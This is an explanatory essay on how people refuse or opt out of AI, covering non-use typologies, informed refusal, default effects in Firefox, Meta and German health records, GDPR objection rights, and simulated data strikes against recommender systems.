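# Public refusal and opt-out movements as a constraint on AI deployment

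## What it means to refuse a technology

At checkpoints in many US airports, a camera and face-recognition software compare the traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document. Some travellers decline to be photographed. Under the Transportation Security Administration's published rules, an officer then checks the document by eye, and the traveller continues to the gate.

People refuse artificial intelligence in many other ways. They switch off features in their software, cancel subscriptions, keep their writing out of training data, strike, and turn up at council meetings to oppose data centres. Refusal, in the sense that covers all of these, is a deliberate decision by people not to use, supply, build, host or be subject to a technology. Customers are only part of the story. An illustrator who withholds drawings from a training set refuses to supply, an engineer who turns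 down a weapons project refuses to build, and a town that votes against a data centre refuses to host. The traveller at the checkpoint refuses to be subject to a system that somebody else bought and runs. (AI engineers mostly use the word for a model that declines a user's request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a study of that behaviour, acknowledges the other meaning, in which refusal is something people do to challenge those with power over them.)

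Several terms are easy to confuse with refusal. Non-use means not using a technology for any reason, so it includes people who never meet the airport camera because tickets cost too much. Refusal is an act, whereas an opt-out is an arrangement that includes people unless they do something to get out, as the checkpoint does. An opt-in leaves them out until they do something to get in. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a product in order to change its maker's conduct. *Non-user* (Sweidan and Ejercito, 2022) describes boycotts as a collective form of voluntary non-use, and notes that some boycotters suspend use for a while and others leave for good. Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system rather than repair it. The agency could abandon its cameras over cost or accuracy without any traveller having refused.

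### Refusers among the non-users

Surveys can count non-users far more easily than refusers. *Internet Dropouts in the USA* (1998), by James Katz and Philip Aspden, reports on telephone surveys of random national samples. In October 1995, about 8% of people were former internet users and about 8% were current users. By November 1996, current users had reached 19% and former users 11%. A count of non-users would have combined those former users with people who had never used the internet.

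*Non-Users Also Matter* (Wyatt, 2003), which builds on Sally Wyatt's earlier work with Graham Thomas and Tiziana Terranova, sorts non-users by whether they have ever used the technology and whether the choice was theirs. Resisters have never used it because they do not want to. Rejecters used it and stopped by choice. The excluded have never used it because they cannot get access, and the expelled used it and then lost access, perhaps because the price rose or because they lost their account when a job ended. Only resisters and rejecters are refusing the technology. A lower price might bring back the expelled but would not persuade a resister, which is one reason a company should want to know which group it is dealing with. Hesselberth (2018), in *Discourses on disconnectivity and the right to disconnect*, records that Wyatt later added forced, reluctant, partial and selective use, since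 many people who count as users use a technology only under pressure or only in part.

Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User* (2009), cut the ground differently. They wrote for designers of interactive systems, and described six forms of non-use:

- **Lagging adoption:** the person has not taken up the technology yet.
- **Active resistance:** the person makes a considered effort to keep it out, over privacy, control of their own time, politics or health.
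- **Disenchantment:** the person uses it grudgingly or in part, with some nostalgia for what it replaced.
- **Disenfranchisement:** money, geography, infrastructure or disability keeps the person out.
- **Displacement:** the person gets the benefit through somebody else, as when one villager owns a telephone and relays messages for the rest. Other scholars call this use by proxy, which is the clearer name, because displacement also means the return of a refused system in another place, under another name or from another supplier.
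- **Disinterest:** the person does not care about the problem that the technology solves.

The list is explicitly provisional and draws on examples from studies of other things. Active resistance is its clearest case of refusal, but it also includes a quieter kind. Four people who were trying to quit smoking agreed to blog about it from their phones. All four failed, and their posts tapered off; one asked why anyone would want to share this with the world. They refused the blog by deciding not to use it, but they had no objection to blogging and no demands for its designers, so a company would have been wrong to interpret their silence as protest.

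Satchell and Dourish mainly oppose the habit of treating every non-user as someone who has not adopted a technology yet. In the sociologist Everett Rogers's standard account of how innovations spread, adoption follows an S-shaped curve from innovators and early adopters through an early and a late majority to the laggards, so anyone who does not use the technology is counted as a later adopter. Researchers use the term "pro-innovation bias" for the underlying assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, preferably soon, and that failing to do so is a defect in the person. Rogers himself warned against it. Satchell and Dourish object that the curve describes people who do not use a technology *yet* and leaves out all other non-users, that it makes non-use look both inevitable and unimportant, and that it reduces the designer's job to turning non-users into users. They cite Philip Agre's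 reading of a paper about a system that tracked people around their workplace. The system's developers discussed the workers' privacy worries at length, but as threats to the project's success.

The adoption curve is often a good forecast. Most Americans who were offline in 1996 did eventually go online. But it is a much worse explanation, because it leaves out people's reasons for saying no and assumes that they only move towards adoption. A 2013 study of Facebook by Eric Baumer and colleagues, summarised by Hesselberth, found no evidence of lagging adopters. It did find people who wanted to quit but had not yet done so, which the researchers called lagging resistance.

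### Saying no with a demand attached

Much of the recent writing on refusal starts from anthropology, where Carole McGranahan distinguishes it from resistance. People who resist push back against someone above them, while people who refuse decline the relationship and act as equals. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), a study of older Korean immigrants, applies the distinction to people who bypass recommendation algorithms. They share links through the messaging app KakaoTalk and talk at senior centres about what they have seen. They have built another way of finding things to watch and read, which suits them better, and they are not campaigning against the algorithm.

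In *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) gave the idea a sharper political form. Medical ethics requires informed consent, which means that a doctor or researcher explains a procedure and asks permission. Benjamin objects that the phrase already favours agreement, because it links giving information to granting permission. Informed refusal links the same information to an expectation that people may well decline, which obliges institutions to address their objections long before recruitment begins. She writes that such a refusal is also "seeded with a vision of what can and should be", so it includes a proposal as well as a criticism.

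Her three cases differ in how much freedom the person had to refuse. At a US clinic for sickle cell disease, Sethe Hart turned down every study that staff proposed for her granddaughter. When a specialist recommended an inhaler, the two went walking every day instead, and Hart predicted that the clinic would credit the inhaler for the girl's better breathing.

The San of southern Africa refused more openly and as a group. In 2010 geneticists published San genomes in *Nature* with the individuals' consent but without going through the San councils. At a 2013 workshop in Kimberley, council members asked geneticists from a new genome programme whether San people would be trained to contribute to the research and challenge it, whether they would share in the benefits, and whether other scientists would need fresh consent each time they reused the data. The geneticists doubted that they could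 control reuse once the data were public. When Benjamin wrote, it was still unclear whether the researchers would follow through on the training.

In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot that gave asylum seekers almost no room to refuse. It used DNA ancestry tests and chemical analysis of hair and nails to check where applicants came from. Giving samples was officially voluntary, but the protocol allowed a case owner to draw a negative inference about the credibility of anyone who refused. Benjamin argues that a choice is coercive if one of the options brings an automatic penalty. The protocol was a little milder, because it told staff not to make refusal the primary reason for rejecting a claim, but an applicant facing deportation still had good reason not to risk refusing. The objections that reached the public came from refugee advocates and from geneticists, who said that genes do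 not track national borders. Benjamin calls these "secondhand refusals" and thinks the project would probably have continued without them.

Data refusal applies the same thinking to the records that digital systems collect. In *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, Cifor, Garcia and eight colleagues (2019) set out 32 statements, nearly all of which pair a refusal with a commitment. They refuse the perpetual use of data about people, and commit to retiring data sets that no longer serve the people they describe. They refuse ultimatums and blocked access, and commit to "no" being a real option online, while conceding that not everyone can opt out safely. They also commit to working within universities and industry to open both up.

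In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias propose examining any refusal along four dimensions: autonomy, time, power and cost. Autonomy is how the refusal accounts for individual and collective interests. Time is whether it reacts to past harm or tries to prevent future harm. Power is the extent to which it makes change possible, and cost is whether it can reduce or spread the penalties that refusers bear. The airport traveller who declines to be photographed refuses before the camera takes the picture and faces little penalty, but acts alone and changes nothing for the next person in the queue. The San councils acted collectively, too late for the genomes published in *Nature* but early enough to bargain over the next project.

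*Data Leverage* (2020) treats informed refusal as a political form of non-use that the public can turn into pressure on technology companies. It also quotes research on people who had deleted an app. Only a minority tried to close their accounts or remove their data, so the rest had stopped using the service but were still supplying it with data.

### Farmers, cars and party lines

People who refuse a technology sometimes later redesign it for their own use. The historian Ronald Kline's *Consumers in the Country* (2000) describes how farm families in the United States did this with the car in the early twentieth century. When city motorists first drove into the countryside, frightening horses and killing poultry, farmers dug ditches across the roads and pressed for tight local limits on cars. Within two decades many of them owned a Ford Model T and had adapted it to farm and household work.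 They jacked up the back of the car, ran a belt from a rear wheel, and used the engine to saw wood, grind feed and drive the washing machine. Accessory firms sold kits for this. Manufacturers later brought out tractors and light trucks that did much of the same work, and the improvised uses faded.

The telephone had a similar history. Rural households shared a single wire, called a party line, and telephone companies wanted them to keep calls short and businesslike. Subscribers instead listened in on each other for company in the evenings. The companies scolded them for years, but manufacturers eventually adapted the equipment to work when several households lifted the receiver at once. Kline treats resistance as an ordinary part of how producers and users settle what a machine is for.

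It helped that the farmers were an enormous market and could work on the technology themselves. They could modify a Model T with hand tools, and a group of neighbours could string its own telephone line. Users have no such access to a chatbot that runs in its maker's data centre, so those who want it changed must usually persuade the company.

Some people who study refusal do not think its goal should be better technology. Thomas Dekeyser, a geographer at the University of Southampton, says in a University of Minnesota Press podcast that reform is inadequate as a politics of technology. His history of refusal ranges from machine breakers in ancient Greece to groups that bombed computer companies in 1980s France. He thinks refusal has become harder because the Luddites rejected particular machines for particular reasons, while computing is now part of most work and social life. The journalist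 Brian Merchant cites the students of New York's Luddite Club, who have given up their phones, as a counterexample. Dekeyser agrees that this is possible, but says people who try it keep telling him how hard it is.

### Exit and voice

A refusal has an effect only when it influences a deployment decision, meaning a choice by a company or public body to release, keep, change, restrict, move or withdraw an AI system. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of putting pressure on a failing organisation. Exit means that customers buy elsewhere or members resign, and managers find out from falling sales or membership. Voice means complaining in order to change the organisation, by letter, petition, protest or vote. Exit takes little effort where alternatives exist, but managers can't tell from a cancelled subscription why the customer left. Voice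 gives them the reason but takes more work, and they can ignore it unless they fear a consequence, which is often exit. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to lorries and stopped complaining, while the state covered the railway's losses. A company whose investors cover its losses, or whose money comes mainly from large business contracts, may be under just as little pressure when its most critical individual users leave. Leaving one supplier is also different from leaving the technology, since, as Sweidan and Ejercito point out, people who quit one company's platform may join a competitor's.

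Some of the people most exposed to a system cannot leave it. The asylum applicants in Britain could not take their claims to another border agency, so the only way to refuse the system was to object to it, and other people did that on their behalf.

### Three hard cases

Someone who has disabled every chatbot on their phone but relies on machine translation to read letters from their landlord would count as an AI user in a survey. *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use* (Baumer, Burrell and colleagues, 2015), which reflects on a workshop of 22 researchers, suggests treating non-use as a practice that people keep renegotiating rather than as an identity. This person's mixed use fits that view. Lindsay Ems found that even the Amish do not shun communication technology altogether but adopt it selectively, according to their religious values. It is therefore sensible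 to describe refusal by function, and to say that this person refuses chatbots but uses translation. Their refusal exerts little pressure because one company may supply both, perhaps from the same model, in which case it has kept its customer.

The employee's case is harder. Her manager orders her to draft reports with an AI tool, but she writes them herself and hands them in without comment. This is refusal, because she could use the tool and decides not to. She has no opt-out available, and she is not boycotting the tool, because she acts alone and asks nothing of its maker. But her manager may well credit the tool for her good reports and renew its licence, much as Sethe Hart expected the clinic to credit the inhaler. People also conceal use. *Why study technology non-use?*, by Baumer, Ames and colleagues, describes research by Neha Kumar in rural India, where women kept their phone use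 mostly hidden and men thought them incapable of using technology and incurious about it. If the employee gives in and uses the tool against her will, she becomes an involuntary user, which the usage figures will not show either.

A bystander filmed by a stranger's AI glasses in a café does not use the glasses, but calling her a non-user ignores the fact that they are filming her. Baumer and colleagues describe the same problem with Google Glass, a computer with a camera worn like spectacles, where wearers and the people around them had to negotiate from moment to moment when the device was acceptable. Another of their examples is Girls Around Me, an app that combined Foursquare and Facebook data to show its user which women were nearby, with their names and photographs. They ask whether those women were users or non-users, and leave the question open.

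If refusing a technology includes refusing to be subject to it, a bystander who notices someone's smart glasses can refuse them by asking the wearer to stop, turning away, or leaving. If she doesn't notice them, she has neither refused nor agreed, and her silence is not evidence of either (theories of consent differ on what would be). Benjamin argues that a person can refuse only after someone has offered them something. An effective refusal for the bystander probably needs a rule made by someone else, such as a café owner's ban or a legislature's restrictions.

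Designers can also accommodate refusal in advance. Satchell and Dourish describe a project on digital screens for inner-city housing in which the most useful informants were residents who opposed the screens. These residents wanted to walk past unnoticed and, ideally, to have the display shut down as they passed. The team kept the screen but, in response to the objections, designed it to show a picture of the city skyline that passers-by could take for decoration, with a sky that changed colour with air quality.

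### Six outcomes

Saying that a refusal "worked" does not specify what happened to the deployment afterward. Six outcomes cover the range of possibilities, and the right-hand column illustrates each with an invented example about the airport cameras.

| Outcome | What happens to the system | At the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | The organisation stops using it | The agency removes the cameras |
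| Delayed | The launch slips, or officials impose a moratorium, a temporary halt to a class of projects or uses | Congress stops new installations for two years |
| Made optional or opt-in | It stays, but people can keep out of it, or stay out until they ask | The camera is off until a traveller requests it |
| Restricted by rule or contract | It stays, within limits that somebody can enforce | A law forbids storing the photographs |
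| Displaced | It returns in another place, under another name or from another supplier | Airlines run the same check at the gate |
| Unchanged apart from the company's messaging | Only the description changes | New signs promise a "seamless" journey |

The rows are not ranked. A traveller who likes the quick check may prefer an opt-in camera to none, and a rule that nobody enforces may be worth less than a delay. A deployment can also move from one row to another, since campaigns against algorithms go through stages. The UK Border Agency's first response to its critics belongs in the bottom row. It said that DNA results would be combined with language analysis and interviews, and it continued the pilot. It later tried to play down the project's significance. Withdrawal and displacement are the hardest pair to tell apart early on, because they look identical on the day the cameras come down.

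## Opt-out switches and what low use of them shows

When a company makes an AI feature optional, it usually leaves the feature on and adds a setting that turns it off. People who object can then refuse easily, and the company can count how many do. In 2026, Mozilla's chief executive reported that about 1% of Firefox users had turned off all of the browser's AI features. The share of people who refuse something depends on what happens if they do nothing, so this figure may not reflect how many users object to AI.

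### How a default works

A default is the option people get when they make no choice. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by researchers who pooled the results of many experiments, gives three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than switching. People also treat it as a recommendation from whoever set it, such as their employer or bank. And once they have the option, they feel it is theirs and are less willing to give it up. These reasons apply to people who know they have a choice. Others keep the default because they have never heard of the setting.

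White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, describes an experiment on organ donation. When the default was not to donate, 42% of participants chose to donate, and when the default was to donate, 82% did. Another group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed to donate. The opt-in figure therefore badly understated people's willingness, while the opt-out figure was nearly right. With an unpopular proposal, the opt-in figure could easily be the more accurate one. White adds that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects, so no standard correction can turn an opt-out rate into a measure of what people want.

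Germany has tried both opt-in and opt-out electronic patient records on most of its population. From January 2021, people with statutory health insurance could apply for a record, which their doctors can share. *Citizen Views on an Opt-Out Approach to National Electronic Health Records* reports that fewer than 1% had signed up by 2023. In January 2025 the insurers began creating a record for everyone who did not object. *Accessing Germany's Electronic Patient Record Through Health Insurer–Provided Apps* (May, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,500 insured people in which 7% said they had objected. *Ein Jahr ePA für alle* (2026), a factsheet from gematik, the agency that runs the system, counted nearly 73 million records by April 2026. That is about 97% of the roughly 75 million people with statutory insurance, so the true share of objectors may be below 7%.

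Insurers also wrote to their members about the new record, so this was not a controlled experiment. But enthusiasm cannot explain much of the rise, since only 12% of people in the 2025 survey had set up their record and used it at least once, while 79% had a record and had never opened it. heise online's *Survey by Data Protection Officers*, which reports the federal data protection commissioner's survey with the same headline figures, adds that 43% wrongly believed a record was created only after they registered and installed an app. At least 11% said they never received their insurer's letter. People knew even less about the details. In vzbv's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026), a survey by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, 74% of insured people who had heard of the record did not know that researchers would be able to use its data.

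Effort also kept people from using the record they had been given by default. May and colleagues interviewed 23 people who had tried to open theirs through an insurer's app. They had to prove their identity with an electronic identity card and a PIN, or with a health card and a PIN that the insurer issues only after a separate identity check. Some had to start again after a technical failure. People who neither use a system nor opt out of it may have other priorities.

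### Firefox's off switch

Mozilla named Anthony Enzor-DeMeo chief executive in December 2025. In interviews before the announcement, he had talked about bringing AI into Firefox and said the features would be optional. Many users were furious anyway. Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’* covered his plans on 16 December and by 19 December reported Mozilla's promise of a single button to disable all the new AI features.

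Firefox 148, which Mozilla scheduled for 24 February 2026, introduced AI controls. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that users can manage individually: page translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews, and a chatbot in the sidebar. A separate setting, "Block AI enhancements", turns off all five and any generative features that Mozilla adds later, and stops the browser from advertising them. Updates do not reset it. The setting does not block traditional machine learning that classifies, ranks or personalises, according to Mozilla documentation quoted in Linux Magazine's *Exploring the Firefox AI Kill Switch and Mozilla's Default Behavior*.

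The backlash probably affected when Mozilla added the switch more than whether it did. Enzor-DeMeo told CNET that the switch was already on Mozilla's roadmap and that he "expedited it" because of the community's feedback, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. He has also said that he was getting annoyed himself at seeing AI pop up everywhere. The users who complained in December got a result before anyone could measure how many people would use the switch.

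In the August essay *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports that about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely in the months after the opt-out switch launched, and 3% turned off specific features. People mostly kept translation and were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI. The Next Web puts Firefox's audience at around 200 million monthly users, so 1% would be about two million people.

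Enzor-DeMeo thinks it would be a mistake to infer that the other users love AI. He cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots, but 59% were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. He concludes from Firefox that "having a way out, an option, is the most important thing".

An opt-out switch can reassure people who never use it, as a shop's returns policy can reassure customers who never return anything, and some Firefox users evidently felt that way. The blogger Hidde found most of the AI features fairly sensible and still welcomed a way to turn them all off. But if the switch reassured people in general, they should have trusted Firefox more after February or stayed with it longer, and Enzor-DeMeo's essay offers no evidence of either. That explanation also suits Mozilla, which presents choice as its advantage over Google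 and Microsoft. One could instead argue that people should control their own software whether or not the control reassures them. That may well be right, but it would be equally right whether 1%, 10% or 50% of users used the switch.

### What 1% is compatible with

Perhaps few Firefox users object to AI, and the critics in December were loud but unrepresentative. The Next Web leans toward this explanation, suggesting that most people who said they wanted a switch either never followed through or found features such as translation too useful to give up.

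Many of those who object may not know about the switch. It is in the desktop browser's settings, which plenty of people never open, and Enzor-DeMeo gives no figure for how many users have heard of it. Others may know about it but not bother, since someone who ignores the chatbot in the sidebar has already refused it and gains little by blocking it.

Use of Firefox's opt-out switch may also be low because the people who object most to AI have already left. Changing browsers is free and takes a few minutes, and because Firefox's code is open, volunteers can publish versions without the AI features. Mozilla's count excludes anyone who left before February 2026, and it may also exclude some people who stayed. If Mozilla relies on the usage data that Firefox sends back, it cannot count users who have turned that reporting off, and people who do so for privacy seem likelier than average to object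 to AI.

For the people in the count, a simple formula combines objection, awareness and action:

*opt-out share = share who object × share of objectors who know of the control × share of those who act*

Very different populations can produce the same 1%:

| Users who object | Objectors who know of the control | Of those, share who act | Opt-out share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
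| 4% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |

The share of people who object equals the opt-out share divided by the other two terms, awareness and action. Neither term can exceed 100%, so the opt-out share is a minimum for objection, provided that only objectors use the switch. It sets no useful maximum, so Mozilla's 1% is consistent with almost any level of objection until somebody measures the other two terms.

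If the 3% of Firefox users who turned off specific features are separate from the 1% who turned off everything, as The Next Web assumes, then 4% turned off something. If 25% of users knew about the switches, and 20% of the objectors who knew about them used them, then 80% of all users objected to at least one feature. That is hard to believe when the features include translation and image descriptions. Awareness and action were probably higher than that, at least among people who objected to particular features, which would mean that fewer users objected.

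In Germany, surveys from before and after the change help estimate what share of objectors opted out. In Deloitte's *Repräsentative Umfrage zur Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen 2024* (2024), a third (285) of 862 people with statutory insurance said in August 2024 that they planned to object to the automatic patient record. If a third of members really objected and 7% opted out, only about one objector in five both knew how to object and did so. But the commissioner's 2025 survey found that only another 5% still wanted to object. Adding them to the 7% gives 12%, which would mean that more than half of the objectors had opted out.

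Both estimates are defensible. Many who told Deloitte they would object may never have felt strongly about it, or may have heard something reassuring. Others may have grown used to a record they would have turned down if asked, as people tend to do with defaults. The surveys cannot separate these groups. Still, both estimates of objection are well above the 7% who opted out.

Opt-out counts can also misrepresent who objects. Australia made its national health record an opt-out scheme as well, and 2,517,921 people, just under 10% of those eligible, had left by the end of January 2019, as iTnews reported in *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*. The following year, Holt, MacGibbon and colleagues surveyed 2,240 Australians for *Knowledge of Australia's My Health Record and factors associated with opting out* (2023). They recruited extra people from groups affected by HIV, so the sample is not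 representative, but it does allow comparisons. People with university degrees were more likely to have opted out. People who were students, unemployed or receiving benefits were less likely to have done so, and they also knew less about the scheme. The survey does not show whether they would have opted out more often if they had known more, but treating the people who opted out as a fair sample of objectors assumes that they would not have.

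A company could find out how many users object by asking them. Mozilla could show a random sample of its users a screen with "on" and "off" side by side and neither preselected, as in the neutral group of the organ donation experiment. Everyone in the sample would know of the control, and either answer would take one click. Apple similarly asks iPhone owners whether an app may track them. The prompt would irritate some people, and its wording would still affect the answers, but Mozilla would learn more about objection from a sample of a few thousand than from the settings of 200 million users.

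### Meta's objection form

In 2024 Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in Europe that it would train AI models on their posts, which led to a legal fight over which default the company could choose. The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan that June, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*. The Decoder reports that one of noyb's objections was that Meta's form made opting out too complicated.

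Meta revived its plan in 2025 and said training would begin on 27 May. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. One such basis is consent, which would have required Meta to ask people first. Meta relied instead on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without permission if it has a lawful purpose and needs the data for it, and if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes Meta's interest as an economic one in developing and marketing a new AI product. Writing before the deadline, the firm explained that Meta could use the data of users who did not object by 27 May. Had Meta relied on consent, it could not have used the data of people who did not respond.

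In a letter on 14 May, noyb demanded opt-in consent instead. It complained that Meta put the burden on users and, as Brussels Signal (2025) reported, that an objection counted only if made before Meta used the data for training. noyb also warned that it could seek an EU-wide injunction and that a class action for damages might follow.

The Verbraucherzentrale in North Rhine-Westphalia, a German consumer organisation, was the first to go to court. It asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction against Meta's training, and the court dismissed the application on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. The judges accepted that legitimate interest could justify the training. The law firm Freshfields (2025) notes that they also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which let an average user object or change who could see their posts easily and without relevant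 technical hurdles. The ruling did not finally settle whether the training was lawful, because the application was for a temporary injunction.

It was reasonable for the court to assess whether people could object, but an easy form is only partial evidence that most people who opposed the use of their posts opted out. A user who overlooked Meta's notice, or meant to deal with it later, would have left their posts in the training set however simple the form was.

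Europeans could still object in late 2026. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes how users go to Meta's privacy centre, choose to object, and fill in a form that asks them why. Two users who posted instructions said that Meta had approved their objections. Meta lists objections to use by its AI and objections to use by third parties as separate options, so users could easily submit one and miss the other. The option to object did not appear on Cole's American accounts. It appeared when she used software that made her seem to be in London, but led to an error message saying that the form was for people in certain regions.

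### Legal rights to object

Meta's form asks for reasons because Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, when an organisation uses their data on the basis of legitimate interest or a public task. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. If the data is used for direct marketing, people can object without giving a reason and the organisation must always stop.

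Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view, and contest the result. The word "solely" could have left a large gap, since many organisations have a member of staff approve what the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

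The EU may soon settle the argument over Meta's legal basis in favour of AI companies. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, approved a change to the GDPR under which companies using personal data "in the context of AI" would generally have a legitimate interest in doing so. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation". The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. The European Parliament still has to agree to the change. If it passes, opt-out would become the normal arrangement for training AI on Europeans' data, and a company in Meta's position would have much less to prove in court.

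California has taken an approach closer to Article 22. Rules that the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025 cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must tell people before they use it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies to businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The opt-out right does not cover the training of AI models. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how many Californians will use the right.

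### Out of an opt-out's reach

None of these rights gives people a general power to remove AI features from the products they use. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that people should always be able to keep their data out of training, but treats the ability to remove AI features altogether as nice to have. Sometimes people can opt out only by leaving the service. In October 2026, Meta announced terms that let it collect content from websites connected to business accounts. In *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) could find no way for a business to opt out short of deleting its account. Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms* (2026) reported that Meta put the terms on hold in November after an outcry.

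Other people's choices are further out of reach. A Facebook user can object to Meta's use of her own posts, but she has no control over what her friends post about her or the photographs they put her in, as CoinGeek pointed out when Meta first announced its plans. Someone who has turned off every AI feature in Firefox may still have a doctor who dictates notes to an AI system, or a colleague who pastes her emails into a chatbot. Their settings govern what happens to her words, and she may never find out. An opt-in would not necessarily protect her either, if the person whom the company asks is the doctor or the colleague. (The question of who should have to act came up again in July 2026 over an Instagram image tool that Meta had by then paused, as NPR's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) noted.)

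Opting out also puts very little pressure on a company that has more data than it needs. Arguing for opt-in in 2025, Schrems said Meta had no need to take everyone's posts, because consent from 10% of its roughly 400 million European users would be enough for a model to learn the EU's languages. If he is right, nine in ten of those users could keep their posts out and Meta could still train the model much as planned. Publishers and artists may have more leverage, because a developer may find their work harder to replace.

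## Withholding data and creative work from AI training

A novelist who has never used a chatbot may still matter to its developer as a supplier of text, although she has no subscription to cancel in protest. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, most of it written for other purposes by people who have no dealings with an AI company.

Search engines relied on outside contributors before AI developers did. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes how content from Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Exchange makes search much more useful, and how search engines used to send those sites visitors in return. A chatbot that answers the question itself sends fewer people to the source. If contributors lose their readers and stop writing, AI developers also lose a source of new text.

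*Data Leverage* describes three ways people can use this dependence. In a data strike, they withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they contribute misleading data so that a system learns the wrong things. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

A data strike is easier for people than a boycott because they can keep using the service. An Amazon customer, for example, could keep shopping there but stop writing reviews. Giving data to a competitor suits small groups, because each extra piece of data improves a system less than the one before. Ratings that make little difference to a large company could greatly improve a start-up's recommendations, although the start-up may still lack the money or users to be a competitive threat.

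### A simulated strike

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender. They used a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, training a standard algorithm on part of the data and testing it on the rest. A film counted as a hit if the user had given it at least four stars and the algorithm put it near the top of that user's list. With everyone's data, the algorithm found 77.4% of the possible hits. Personalisation added only 1.4 percentage points compared with giving every user the same list, ranked by average rating. Even that small gain can be worth a lot of money to a company like Netflix.

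The researchers then deleted the ratings of a random 30% of users, who could still use the recommender but got the unpersonalised list. They considered 30% realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that about that share of consumers had boycotted or favoured a product for political reasons. Hits fell to 76.7%, which removed about half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of an algorithm from 1999. A boycott, in which 30% of users left altogether, did far more damage. Hits fell to 53.9% because the company lost all the hits from films those users would have watched and liked.

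The researchers repeated the strike on a dataset with 20 times as many ratings:

| Strike by 30% of users | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, the strike mostly hurt the strikers, who gave up their personal recommendations. A novelist who keeps her books out of a training set does not get a worse chatbot as a result, so the bottom row is the better guide for her. The 4.2% loss there is small for a strike by nearly a third of users. Film ratings are only a rough stand-in for the text that trains a language model, but the problem of scale is probably worse for language models.

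### One blog among 45 million sites

Dolma, an open training set for language models, draws on about 45 million web domains. No developer would notice one blogger's withdrawal, so the blogger could reasonably conclude that refusing is pointless.

She would have a better case for refusing if many similar people joined her, or if few others could supply what she does. Vincent and colleagues also simulated strikes by half the members of particular groups. When half the women struck, hits fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. When half the fans of horror films struck, the remaining fans lost about seven times as much as other users, and in a similar strike by under-18s, the rest of that group lost about nine times as much. These losses are small, and a strike by half the artists left the other artists with slightly better recommendations. Still, a group with unusual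 tastes can make a service worse for people like themselves, which might help a specialist competitor attract them. People can also coordinate without withholding anything. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes how listeners can promote songs by reordering their playlists.

News publishers benefit from their size and from having material that is hard to replace. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found news outlets that blocked every popular AI crawler except one, because the outlets had a licensing agreement with that crawler's owner. For these publishers, refusal was part of doing business with AI companies, and a large enough payment could end it.

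### Robots.txt and terms of use

Most site owners who want to keep their pages out of training use robots.txt, a type of plain text file that dates from 1994. Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. Before copying anything, a crawler that honors robots.txt checks the file, which has the same address on every site, for rules under its own name. To block OpenAI's training crawler, for example, an owner names GPTBot in the file and disallows the whole site. A crawler that the file doesn't name follows any rules written for all crawlers. If there are none, it treats the whole site as open.

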